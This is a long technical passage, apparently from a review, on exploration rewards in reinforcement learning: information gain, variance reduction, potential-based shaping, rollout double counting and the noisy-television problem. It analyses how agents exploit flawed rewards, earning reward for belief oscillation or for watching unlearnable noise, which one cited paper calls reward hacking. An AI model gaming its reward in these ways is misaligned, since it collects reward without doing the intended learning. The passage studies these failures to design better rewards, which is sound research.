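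The first equality needs a correct model and prior. Suppose the true values in the one-reading example have variance 9, while the model's prior still has variance 1. After the reading, the model's variance is 0.5, but the average squared error is 2.5. The agent gets the same reward as before because the reward calculation doesn't use the true variance. The reward might still rank two policies correctly, but the proof no longer guarantees it. MacKay's abstract says that all three of his criteria depend on a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

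For lower uncertainty to mean lower error, updating must also be exact, meaning that the new beliefs are the ones Bayes' rule gives. Suppose a faulty update counts one reading as two independent readings. The model's calculated variance is then 0.33 instead of 0.5, so the reward is 0.67 instead of 0.5. But the average squared error is 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 from a correct update. Large neural networks almost always use approximate updates, so their designers cannot assume that this condition holds.

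For lower uncertainty to mean lower error, $U_t$ must cover the same inputs as the goal, with the same weights. Cohn and colleagues meet this condition by drawing their reference points from the distribution of inputs on which they measure error. If the reward covers other inputs, the agent can earn it by learning things the designer has no use for.

The second equality needs the reward to telescope, so it holds only without discounting. The squared movement of the mean telescopes on average, but not in any single campaign. In the Gaussian example, the expected squared movement is 0.5 for the first reading and 0.17 for the second, which add up to the fall in variance from 1 to 0.33. DeGroot proves that expected information adds up in this way for every measure of his type. He presents this as a correction to the literature, including Lindley's 1956 paper, which had treated the property as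 unique to the entropy-based measure. Expected absolute movement does not add up, so an agent can earn more of it by taking a longer route to the same beliefs.

Finally, an agent has to plan far enough ahead to find the policy with the highest total reward. Suppose the unknown is +1 if two hidden switches match and −1 if they don't, with each switch equally likely to be on or off. Looking at one switch leaves the variance at 1, while looking at both reduces it to 0. An agent that considers only the next step would see no benefit in looking at either switch, so it would spend its budget on any other measurement with a small immediate benefit.

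Planning matters even more when the agent has to move around. Cohn (1993) pointed out that an explorer cannot jump to a remote part of the space and has to choose among the inputs it can reach next. A route through uninformative places may then be worthwhile. With a Gaussian process whose kernel and noise level stay fixed, the agent could in principle plan every measurement in advance, because the readings do not affect the variance. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 locations from 100, so designers usually plan only one step at a time. Huang and colleagues also plan only one step ahead with their loss-driven scores. They acknowledge that this falls short of the optimum, but the scores still performed well in their experiments.

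### Rewards that fade

An exploration reward should also become small once there is little left to learn. Otherwise, an agent with an external task may keep exploring places it already understands. In the Gaussian example, the information gain falls from 0.35 for the first reading to 0.048 for the tenth and 0.005 for the hundredth.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version of this result. In their setting, the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise of constant size. They show that the information-gain reward converges to zero as data accumulate if the posterior concentrates on the true function and noise level. Such concentration requires a prior that gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth, and data that can distinguish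 the truth from the alternatives. Prediction error has no such guarantee, since noise can keep it high indefinitely.

The bonus therefore also eventually stops distorting the external task. Caron and colleagues show that the value of each state, with the bonus included, converges to its value under the external reward alone. Houthooft and colleagues had earlier used information gain as a reward in *VIME*, but without such a proof.

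Convergence can be slow. For a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true function is. With $d=2$ and $\alpha=2$, halving this quantity takes 8 times as much data. With $d=8$ and the same smoothness, it takes 64 times as much. The rate typically applies to random sampling, and an agent that chooses its observations well may be able to improve on it.

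The theorem shows that learning implies a small reward, but the converse does not hold. In the Gaussian example, the information gain shrinks at the same rate whatever the readings are. If the instrument adds 3 to every reading and the model does not account for this, the reward still falls to 0.005 by the hundredth reading, but the estimate settles about 3 units from the true value.

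## Can an agent earn reward for changing its beliefs without learning more?

An agent can do this if the reward counts the size of each change in its beliefs and ignores the direction. Suppose again that an unknown value has prior variance 1. One reading with noise variance 1 cuts the variance to 0.5 and moves the posterior mean by an average of 0.56 in either direction. Four quick readings with noise variance 4 lead to the same posterior, because their average has noise variance 1, but the agent is rewarded for four movements instead of one.

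| Quick reading | Variance afterwards | Fall in variance | Expected absolute movement of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.357 |
| Second | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.291 |
| Third | 0.571 | 0.095 | 0.246 |
| Fourth | 0.500 | 0.071 | 0.213 |
| Total | | 0.500 | 1.108 |

The total fall in variance is the same as for one slow reading, but the total absolute movement is about twice as large. Noise pushes the estimate up and then down, and the agent earns reward for movement in both directions. If the agent splits the slow reading into $n$ quick ones, each with noise variance $n$, the total movement is roughly $0.55\sqrt n$. A hundred readings would therefore earn about 5.5 and lead to the same final beliefs.

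On many instruments the noise variance is inversely proportional to the exposure time, so the four quick readings take as long as the slow one. An agent that controls the exposure then has a reason to keep it short. If it stops after two quick readings, it earns 0.65 in half the time, more than the 0.56 for the slow reading, but the final variance is 0.67 instead of 0.5. The reward is therefore misaligned with the goal even though the model is correct.

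One-step learning progress has the same problem here. Each update moves the mean part of the way towards the new reading, so the error on that reading falls by the distance the mean moved.

### Rises in uncertainty

An absolute change in variance also pays the agent when the model becomes less certain. A beta distribution, written Beta$(a,b)$, is a common way to describe beliefs about a success rate. Each success adds one to $a$ and each failure adds one to $b$. The mean is $a/(a+b)$ and the variance is

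$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}.$$

Under Beta(9,1), the expected success rate is 0.9, with variance 0.0082. A failure changes the beliefs to Beta(9,2) and raises the variance to 0.0124.

| Next outcome | Probability | New variance | Signed fall | Absolute change | Fall, with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.0069 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 0.0124 | −0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0 |
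| Average | | 0.0074 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |

The absolute reward is on average about twice the expected fall in variance. Setting negative rewards to zero, known as clipping, removes the reward for the failure itself, but the agent still earns reward when the variance comes back down. If three successes follow the failure, the beliefs reach Beta(12,2), whose variance is again 0.0082. The signed rewards for these four trials add up to almost zero, the clipped ones to 0.0042 and the absolute ones to 0.0084.

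Some belief-based rewards for language models clip each change at zero, so that only falls in uncertainty count. Since $\max(x,0)=\tfrac12(x+|x|)$, the clipped total is half the net fall plus half the total absolute change. The agent is therefore still rewarded for back-and-forth changes, at half the rate it would be if every absolute change counted in full.

Refitting a model after every observation can produce these rewards without any learning. Suppose randomness in the fitting adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$ to each estimate of uncertainty. A clipped reward then averages about $0.56s$ per step even if the true uncertainty never changes, which adds up to about $56s$ over 100 steps. If negative rewards are kept, every error except the first and the last cancels in the total, which is another good reason to keep them.

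### A stricter comparison of policies

Final variance measures what an agent has learned about one quantity. Viteri and colleagues compare policies by all the evidence the policies gather. They call each way the environment might respond to actions a world, and the agent does not know which world it is in. Running a policy for $t$ steps produces a history of actions and observations, and each world gives a different probability distribution over possible histories.

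Write $E(Q)$ for the distribution of one policy's history in world $Q$, and $T(Q)$ for the distribution of another's. A decoder $G$ is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns the first history into an imitation of the second without knowing the world. The error of the best decoder in its worst world is

$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\ \sup_Q\ d\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Policy $A$ is at least as informative as policy $B$ if, for a $B$-history of any fixed length, this error can be brought as close to zero as desired by running $A$ for long enough. If the reverse does not hold, $A$ strictly dominates $B$.

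A completely exploring policy is at least as informative as every other policy. Some environments have no such policy. For example, if an agent's first action lets it read either of two unknown bits, and nothing afterwards reveals the other, no policy reveals both.

A reward fails this test when a policy that earns the most reward is strictly dominated. Viteri and colleagues find that several well-known exploration rewards fail it.

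### The alarm

In the main example, an alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm whichever it chooses.

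Inspecting is more informative than any policy that might skip inspection. A decoder can copy the alarm observations from an inspector's history and generate the display's outputs from the known rule, but an agent that skipped inspection cannot recover the missing answer. The alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its error in reproducing the inspection is $(1-s)/2$ at every finite time, or 1/2 if it never inspects.

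An agent rewarded for surprisal keeps earning reward from the display because its colours remain unpredictable, although they reveal nothing about the alarm. Every policy that maximises surprisal skips inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. Every policy that maximises a bonus for rarely seen observations over a fixed run of at least 64 steps also skips it. Empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence a future observation, is also higher for the display, because the buttons control the digits.

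Information gain favours inspection at every fixed deadline and with any discount factor below 1. But over unlimited time without discounting, every policy earns 2 bits, the entropy of the prior in this example. As the silence continues, an agent that skipped inspection becomes almost certain that the alarm will never ring, so its average uncertainty also falls to zero. The undiscounted total depends only on the first and last beliefs, so in the limit an agent earns nothing extra for having the answer at the start.

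### Four bits at once, or three in sequence

The four-bit example is the clearest case of an agent earning reward for the path its beliefs take. There are sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. One policy learns all four bits at once, and the other learns only three, one after another.

When the agent learns the answer under the first policy, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the probability of each of the other fifteen falls from 1/16 to 0. The absolute changes add up to $15/16+15/16=1.875$. Under the second policy, each bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, so the absolute changes add up to 1 per bit. Viteri and colleagues compare this reward with three others.

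| Reward, without discounting | Four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of probability (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.875 | 3 |

The absolute changes in the agent's probabilities in one update can never add up to more than 2, however much it learns. Learning three bits one at a time would therefore earn more than learning a thousand bits at once. Only steep discounting helps, because learning three bits in sequence still earns more than learning four at once whenever the discount factor exceeds about 0.56. A decoder that must supply the fourth bit after the agent has learned only three can only guess, so its error remains 1/2.

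The Hellinger and absolute rewards come from work by Orseau and colleagues (2013), who proved that agents using them learn to predict what will happen from the point they have reached. The example is consistent with that result because, once the agent has chosen the three-bit policy, no later action can reveal the fourth bit, so the agent still predicts its own future accurately. But it has missed what it could have learned by taking the other first action.

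Both rewards also favour inspection in the alarm example, so they do not fail in every case. The next table summarises the examples, including three rewards tested in small environments where one action reveals an unknown bit. An error of zero means every policy with the highest reward gathers all the available evidence. A range means policies with different errors tie for the highest reward. The errors can't be used to rank the rewards because the examples differ.

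| Reward | Example and way of adding up | Error of the highest-earning policies |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain or Brier | Alarm, discounted | 0 |
| Information gain or Brier | Alarm, undiscounted, unlimited time | 0 to 1/2 |
| Information gain or Brier | Four bits | 0 |
| Hellinger or absolute | Alarm | 0 |
| Hellinger or absolute | Four bits, discount factor of 0.9 or more | 1/2 |
| Rarely seen observations | Alarm, fixed run of 64 steps or more | 1/2 |
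| Rarely seen observations | Alarm, unlimited total or long-run average | 0 to 1/2 |
| Surprisal, or a squared variant | Alarm, discounted | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm, discounted or long-run average | 1/2 |
| Entropy of actions and next states | Five states, discounted | 1/3 |
| Entropy of the states visited | Three states, discounted | 1/2 |
| Skills that lead to distinguishable states | Five states, long-run state probabilities | 1/4 to 1/2 |

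### Scores that always reward more evidence

Information gain and the Brier reward succeed in the four-bit example because, on average, each equals the rise in a fixed score of the model's beliefs. Let $p_t$ be the posterior over worlds after $t$ steps and let $\Psi$ be the score. The total expected reward is then

$$J_\Psi(\pi)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Psi(p_t)]-\Psi(p_0).$$

For information gain, $\Psi$ is the negative entropy, and for Brier it is the sum of the squared probabilities. Viteri and colleagues prove that if $\Psi$ is continuous and strictly convex, a policy that strictly dominates another always earns more reward. The theorem requires finitely many worlds, actions and observations, and a prior that gives every world nonzero probability.

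Strict convexity means that a mixture of two different beliefs scores less than the average of their scores. The model's current belief is a mixture of the beliefs it could hold after seeing the evidence, so evidence that can change the belief raises the expected score. If a score is convex but not strictly convex, useful evidence may not raise it. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.9, and a weak test will change this to either 0.85 or 0.95 with equal chance. The probability of the most likely answer stays at 0.9 on average, so a reward based on increases in that probability gives no expected reward for the test. The sum of squared probabilities rises from 0.820 to an average of 0.825.

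The restriction to finitely many worlds matters because the beliefs average over worlds, while the comparison uses the worst one. If the least likely world has prior probability $a$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error in any world is at most $\varepsilon/a$. The alarm example has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so no single bound of this kind covers them all. Viteri and colleagues extend the result for information gain to some infinite classes of worlds, under further conditions that the alarm example does not meet.

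Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any class of worlds, as a weighted sum of the errors in imitating a long list of other policies. It is mainly a theoretical reference, since no algorithm can compute such a score accurately for every computable policy. They compared a simplified version with Brier in a planning study of 22 small classes of worlds, testing how well a three-step history could reproduce the hardest four-step one. The simplified version did better in 18 classes, tied in two and did worse in two. But in an earlier benchmark with a different measure, a related score never beat Brier, with five ties and five losses. They designed the later comparisons after inspecting the cases, and they say they have not established a general practical advantage.

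These results all assume that the agent computes its beliefs exactly and maximises its reward exactly. A real agent may fail to find the policy that exploits a flawed reward, or may gather useful data by accident during training.

### Paying only for the difference

If an agent's reward at each step is the change in some score of its beliefs, the rewards telescope, and their sum depends only on the first and last scores. An agent whose beliefs change and then return to where they began therefore earns zero in total. If the reward is the absolute value of each change instead, any change in the score along the way makes the total positive. A reward that gives a positive total when beliefs end where they started therefore cannot be a difference in a score of those beliefs.

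Reinforcement learning has a standard method built on such differences. Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, which is known as reward shaping, and these additions can distract the agent from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed adding

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the task's discount factor. Over $T$ steps, the discounted additions come to

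$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the task continues forever, the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, then the first term vanishes. Every policy gets the same addition from a given starting state, so the best policy for the original task stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, additions of any other form may change which policy is best. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to such additions.

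Shaping can still affect how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that exploration rewards may not have the potential-based form, so they may change the optimal policy. They also tend to depend on what the agent has already seen, which is not part of the environment's state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) therefore allows the potential to depend on any variables in tasks that end. The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ now matters because it can differ between policies, so the paper derives a condition on the end of the episode that is sufficient to keep the optimal policies unchanged.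 A follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), gives several ways to convert an arbitrary exploration reward into this form, so that an agent that has reached an optimal policy cannot exploit it.

That conversion protects an external task. If the model itself is the goal and there is no external reward, removing the leftover term would make every policy earn the same total, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The designer should instead keep the term and choose a potential that measures the goal. With $\Phi=-U$, where $U_t$ is the average predictive variance over the inputs that matter, the reward and its discounted total are

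$$r_t=U_t-\gamma U_{t+1},\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t=U_0-\gamma^TU_T .$$

With the potential-based reward, the policy with the highest expected total over a fixed number of steps is the one with the lowest expected final uncertainty, even when rewards are discounted. The plain difference $U_t-U_{t+1}$ does not guarantee this under discounting. Suppose one policy cuts the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 on its first step and then learns nothing, while another spends 19 steps reaching a better site and cuts it from 1 to 0.4 on the twentieth. With $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted total of the plain difference is 0.50 for the first policy and 0.23 for the second. The potential-based totals are 0.82 and 0.86, which correctly rank the second policy higher.

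Both policies must run for the same number of steps. If the agent can decide when to stop, its decision changes the factor $\gamma^T$, and it may gain by continuing after it has stopped learning.

### Weights that change over time

Multiplying each difference by a changing weight $w_t$ brings the intermediate beliefs back into the total:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}w_t(U_t-U_{t+1})=w_0U_0-w_{T-1}U_T+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(w_t-w_{t-1})U_t .$$

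When the weights rise, the last sum is larger if the model stays uncertain for longer, so the agent can earn more reward by delaying useful measurements. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, a policy that removes 0.5 of the uncertainty with its first measurement and 0.1 with its second earns 0.18. A policy that removes none with its first and 0.5 with its second earns 0.40, although it ends with more uncertainty. Falling weights, such as those in ordinary discounting, favour early gains over larger late ones.

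The rising weight in Kalinin's microscope study gives the controller some incentive to delay. This incentive should fade as the weight levels off near one.

A potential that changes over time is less of a problem, because the shaping terms still cancel as long as the value added on entering a state is the value subtracted on leaving it. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending shaping to such potentials.

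Learning progress can also fail to telescope because each reward may use different data. Viteri and colleagues study a version in which the agent earns reward when an update lets its model describe the stored history more briefly. Each update compares the old and new models on the same history, but that history has grown by the next update. In one construction, every observation after the first repeats it, and the best model is always a copy of the history so far. Each new observation makes that copy outdated, so every later update earns at least one unit of reward and the total is infinite. With a different language for the descriptions, the later rewards vanish. Both languages are deliberately artificial, but the example shows that an agent can keep earning reward for improving its model when there is nothing left to learn.

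### Paying twice for the same discovery

An agent can also earn too much if it collects several rewards before the model updates. This happens when an agent plans in a learned model of its environment. It imagines a short sequence of steps, called a rollout, and adds up the rewards it expects at each step. Since the rollout produces no real data, it leaves the model's uncertainty unchanged.

An agent imagines taking three readings of the same value, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1. A single reading has an information gain of 0.35. If the agent scores each reading with the same unchanged model, the total is 1.04. The three readings would provide only 0.69, because the second and third partly repeat the first. Three readings of unrelated values would provide the full 1.04, but the agent gives both plans the same score.

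Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, address this double payment with a reward called Conditional Information Gain. It starts from the chain rule for information,

$$I(w;s_{1:T}\mid D)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(w;s_t\mid s_{<t},D),$$

where $w$ stands for the unknown parameters of the environment, $D$ for the real data so far, and $s_{<t}$ for the earlier steps of the rollout. Each step should earn only the information that neither the stored data nor the earlier steps already provide.

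Computing these terms exactly is impractical for large neural networks, so Joseph and colleagues use an ensemble of five networks that predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, the model has more to learn. Let $K_{jt}$ measure how similar the pattern of disagreement is at steps $j$ and $t$, so that $K_{tt}$ is the total disagreement at step $t$. The reward is

$$r_t=\log\!\big(K_{tt}+\eta-k_t^\top(K_{<t}+\eta I)^{-1}k_t\big),$$

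where $K_{<t}$ and $k_t$ hold the similarities among the earlier steps and between them and step $t$, and $\eta$ is the estimated noise. Apart from the logarithm and the added noise, this is the Gaussian process formula for predictive variance, with the earlier imagined steps in place of measurements. The formula subtracts whatever disagreement those steps would already have resolved.

If the disagreement is 100 times the noise and $\eta=1$, the first visit to a place earns 4.62. A second visit with the same pattern of disagreement earns only 0.69, while a visit to a place with an unrelated pattern still earns 4.62. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the determinant of $K+\eta I$, whatever the order of the steps. In training, the agent discounts the rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so this total is only approximately what it maximises.

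With five networks, the full pattern of disagreement in this formula can vary in at most four independent directions, so a single imagined observation may use up most of the available reward. Joseph and colleagues therefore replace each block of that pattern with its trace, a single number. This allows every step of a 15-step rollout to contribute, but the result is no longer a strict bound on information gain.

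The reward was compared with six others on twelve tasks in simulated grid worlds, mazes and robot workspaces. The agents received no external reward and were scored on how often they happened to solve the task or how much of the environment they covered. The closest comparison is with Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble but rewards the disagreement at each step separately. In a sequence of seven rooms, agents with the conditional reward succeeded about ten times as often. The gains in the robot tasks were largest where consecutive steps tended to explore the same gap in the model.

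The conditional reward had the best overall score, but other methods beat it on some tasks. In one maze without distractions, a method that rewards visiting widely spread states succeeded about twice as often. In a simple workspace with few configurations to discover, Plan2Explore reached full coverage first.

Plan2Explore also lacks the logarithm and the noise term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction for earlier steps. A separate test with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze does isolate it. Without the correction, the agents still explored the maze, but more slowly. Late in training, the earlier steps of a rollout accounted for 10 to 25% of the disagreement at the most uncertain steps, so the double counting was moderate. Joseph and colleagues did not report whether the learned models became more accurate, so these results are only indirect evidence of better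 modelling.

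## Do these rewards pay for noise that cannot be learned?

A reward based on prediction error continues for as long as the agent keeps watching noise, while one based on exact information gain shrinks over time. Most practical rewards use estimates of how the model has changed, and noise can change these estimates even when the model has learned nothing.

Suppose an agent repeatedly tosses a fair coin, starting with a uniform prior over the chance of heads. It gradually becomes confident that the chance is about one half, but the next toss stays just as hard to predict. In the table, half of the tosses so far were heads.

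| Tosses so far | Expected surprisal of the next toss, in bits | Expected information gain about the bias, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 |

Over 1,000 tosses, the surprisal adds up to about 1,005 bits, while the entropy of the beliefs about the bias falls by only 3.9 bits. Each further bit of information requires roughly quadrupling the total number of tosses.

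The two rewards differ by the irreducible part of the uncertainty. For an observation $y$ and an unknown $\theta$,

$$H(y)=I(\theta;y)+\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y\mid\theta)],$$

where $H(y)$ is the surprisal the model expects, $I(\theta;y)$ is the information gain, and the last term is the randomness that would remain if $\theta$ were known. For the first toss, these are 1, 0.279 and 0.721 bits.

Rewarding surprisal instead of information gain can change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent can also read any of 1,000 switches, each with a fixed position and a 0.7 chance of being on. Reading a new switch gives an expected surprisal of 0.88 bits, and the same expected information gain, because it settles the switch's position for good. A toss of the fair coin gives an average surprisal of at least 1 bit, whatever the agent predicts. Over 1,000 steps, tossing the coin every time therefore maximises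 surprisal. An agent rewarded for information gain would read the switches instead, since a toss never gives more than 0.28 bits of information gain.

### The television in the maze

Researchers call rewarding unlearnable noise the noisy-television problem, after an agent that keeps watching a screen because it cannot predict the next image. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's work in 1991 and describes learning progress as the first proposed solution.

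In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested prediction error as a reward on a much larger scale. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no external reward. Each agent predicted a compressed version of the next image, and its reward was the squared error of that prediction. With one method of compression, the agents scored more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games.

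These scores partly reflect how people design games. In *Breakout*, for example, every broken brick earns points and leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that avoids predictable images therefore plays fairly well. In some other games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues did not see the agents get stuck on noise in these games, so they built a maze of nine rooms to test for it, with an external reward only in the last room. Agents trained on the external reward alone never found it, while those with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

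*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, because the agent earns its reward without gaining useful information. The maze experiment measured success at the task, so it does not show how accurate the agents' models became. Burda and colleagues also point out that the same kind of permanent prediction error can arise in an environment that is not truly random, if the model is too simple or the agent sees only part of the environment.

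### Surprise without noise

In a deterministic environment, surprisal is a reasonable measure of information. Once the agent knows which environment it is in, it can predict every observation, so the last term in the equation above is zero and expected surprisal equals information gain. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent relied on this. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he explains that the agent works only in deterministic environments and that, with noise, it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

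In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) rewarded an agent for information gain. Their agent keeps a probability for each of a countable set of possible environments, some of which may be random, and seeks observations that change these probabilities. They show that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

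If the agent is already confident in an environment from the set that describes the static correctly, more static does not change its beliefs. If the agent is still unsure how the static behaves, it may watch for a while, as with the coin. But the expected total information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, so when that entropy is finite, the agent cannot keep earning reward from noise at a steady rate.

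*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, puts a source of random observations next to the starting square of a small grid. Two agents that seek unpredictable observations stop exploring and watch the noise constantly, while the agent rewarded for information gain explores normally. The designers built this grid to trap the first two agents, so it illustrates the theory but does not show how often the problem occurs. The randomly coloured display in the alarm example also attracted an agent rewarded for surprisal, because the colours were unpredictable.

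### Noise in an estimated change

In practice, designers usually have to estimate how much the model has improved. Suppose the agent estimates its error twice, each time with an independent, normally distributed measurement error of standard deviation $s$. If the model has learned nothing in between, the difference between the two estimates has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$. Its average absolute size is

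$$\sqrt{2}\,s\times\sqrt{2/\pi}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.13s.$$

An agent rewarded for the absolute change therefore earns about 113$s$ over 100 comparisons without learning anything.

Real learning can also have little effect on this reward. Suppose the true error at location A falls by $0.1s$ between two estimates. The average absolute change there is still only about $1.13s$. At location B there is nothing left to learn, but the estimates are twice as noisy, so the average absolute change is about $2.26s$ and the agent receives twice as much reward as at A.

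Averaging reduces the reward for noise slowly. If each estimate is the mean of $n$ independent measurements, this reward falls by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 measurements per estimate. Keeping the sign of the change works better because the errors then largely cancel, as they do with refitting.

Noise can also move the model itself. A simple learner updates its prediction $w$ by a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of each error:

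$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha(y_t-w_t).$$

If the readings $y_t$ have a constant mean and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction never settles. Its average absolute movement per reading approaches

$$\frac{2\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi(2-\alpha)}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, this is about 0.082 per reading, or 82 over 1,000 readings. If the learner instead averages all its readings, its estimate moves by only about 5.5 in total between the first reading and the thousandth. But it then responds very slowly if the true value changes later, so designers often keep the step size fixed.

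One-step learning progress, which uses the same reading for training and testing, also averages 0.082 here. If the agent measures the errors before and after the update on a fresh reading, the average improvement is zero once the learner has reached its steady state.

### Learners that slow down

A different remedy is to improve the learner and keep the reward simple. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 rewards for an agent that divides its time among several prediction targets. At each step, the agent picks one target, receives a reading, and updates that target's separate learner. The goal is a low squared error across all the targets, measured against their true means.

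Their simplest problem has four targets. Two are distractors with a constant mean of zero and a noise variance of 1, one never changes, and one drifts continually but has no measurement noise. A good agent should sample all four at first, then spend most of its time on the drifting target, where there is always something new to learn.

One of the rewards was weight change, the absolute change in a learner's parameters. Each learner in this problem has a single parameter, its prediction, so weight change is how far the prediction moves. For a Gaussian belief with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, Bayesian surprise reduces to a similar quantity, $(w_t-w_{t+1})^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

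With a fixed step size, agents rewarded for weight change or for an approximate form of Bayesian surprise were distracted by the noisy targets. Rewards based on averaged errors or on the variance of the predictions worked better, but some needed careful tuning. For example, one reward is the absolute difference between the average squared errors in two time windows. Only one combination of window settings led to the right behaviour, and most of the others led the agent to sample the targets almost equally or to favour the distractors.

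Linke and colleagues then used a method called Autostep to give each learner its own adjustable step size. Autostep reduces the step size when successive errors keep changing sign, because the predictions are probably bouncing around the right value. It keeps the step size large when the errors keep the same sign, so that the learner can catch up. The weights of the learners for the noisy targets therefore changed less and less, and the reward based on weight change began to be higher for the drifting target.

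| Reward, with Autostep | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Weight change | 0.108 |
| Average error, scaled by its variability | 0.109 |
| Absolute change in the variance of the prediction | 0.110 |
| Absolute change in average squared error | 0.124 |
| Squared error | 0.292 |

Across the rewards, the error was about half what it had been with fixed step sizes. Even the windowed reward, which still led to nearly uniform sampling, reached 0.124, so most of the improvement probably came from better learners. The gap between 0.124 and 0.108 is more useful for judging how much the choice of reward mattered.

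The main results held when Linke and colleagues used a different algorithm to choose the targets. They tested more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, with 200 runs each. The figures in the table are for the best settings, chosen by the same error that the table reports. A designer who doesn't know the true means could not choose settings this way. Autostep also takes time to detect noise, so the agents using it kept sampling the distractors for longer than the best agents with fixed step sizes.

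### Subtracting the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang's reward is the model's current prediction error minus an estimate of the part that learning cannot remove. A second network, the critic, provides this estimate by predicting the model's error on a transition after an update. As the model and the critic learn, the reward for a noisy transition should approach zero, while a transition that the model can still learn continues to earn reward.

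They tested the idea on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always show the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the learnable half, which directly tests whether the reward produced a better model. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of late steps spent there |
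|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Error above a floor estimated separately for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Error above a floor predicted by a network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error above the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

One-step learning progress did much better than prediction error but worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the shortfall to the high variance of an error floor estimated from a single observation. Training and testing on the same pattern probably contributed too, because the agent could earn reward when the model's predictions moved towards a random pattern that would never appear again.

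The time spent among learnable cells does not fully explain the results. Agents with the bonus for rarely visited cells spent more of their late steps among learnable cells than the random agents did, but had more than twice the error. One-step learning progress and the separate estimates for each cell led agents to spend almost the same share of their late steps among learnable cells, but the errors were very different. Earlier visits, or the order of the visits, must also have mattered.

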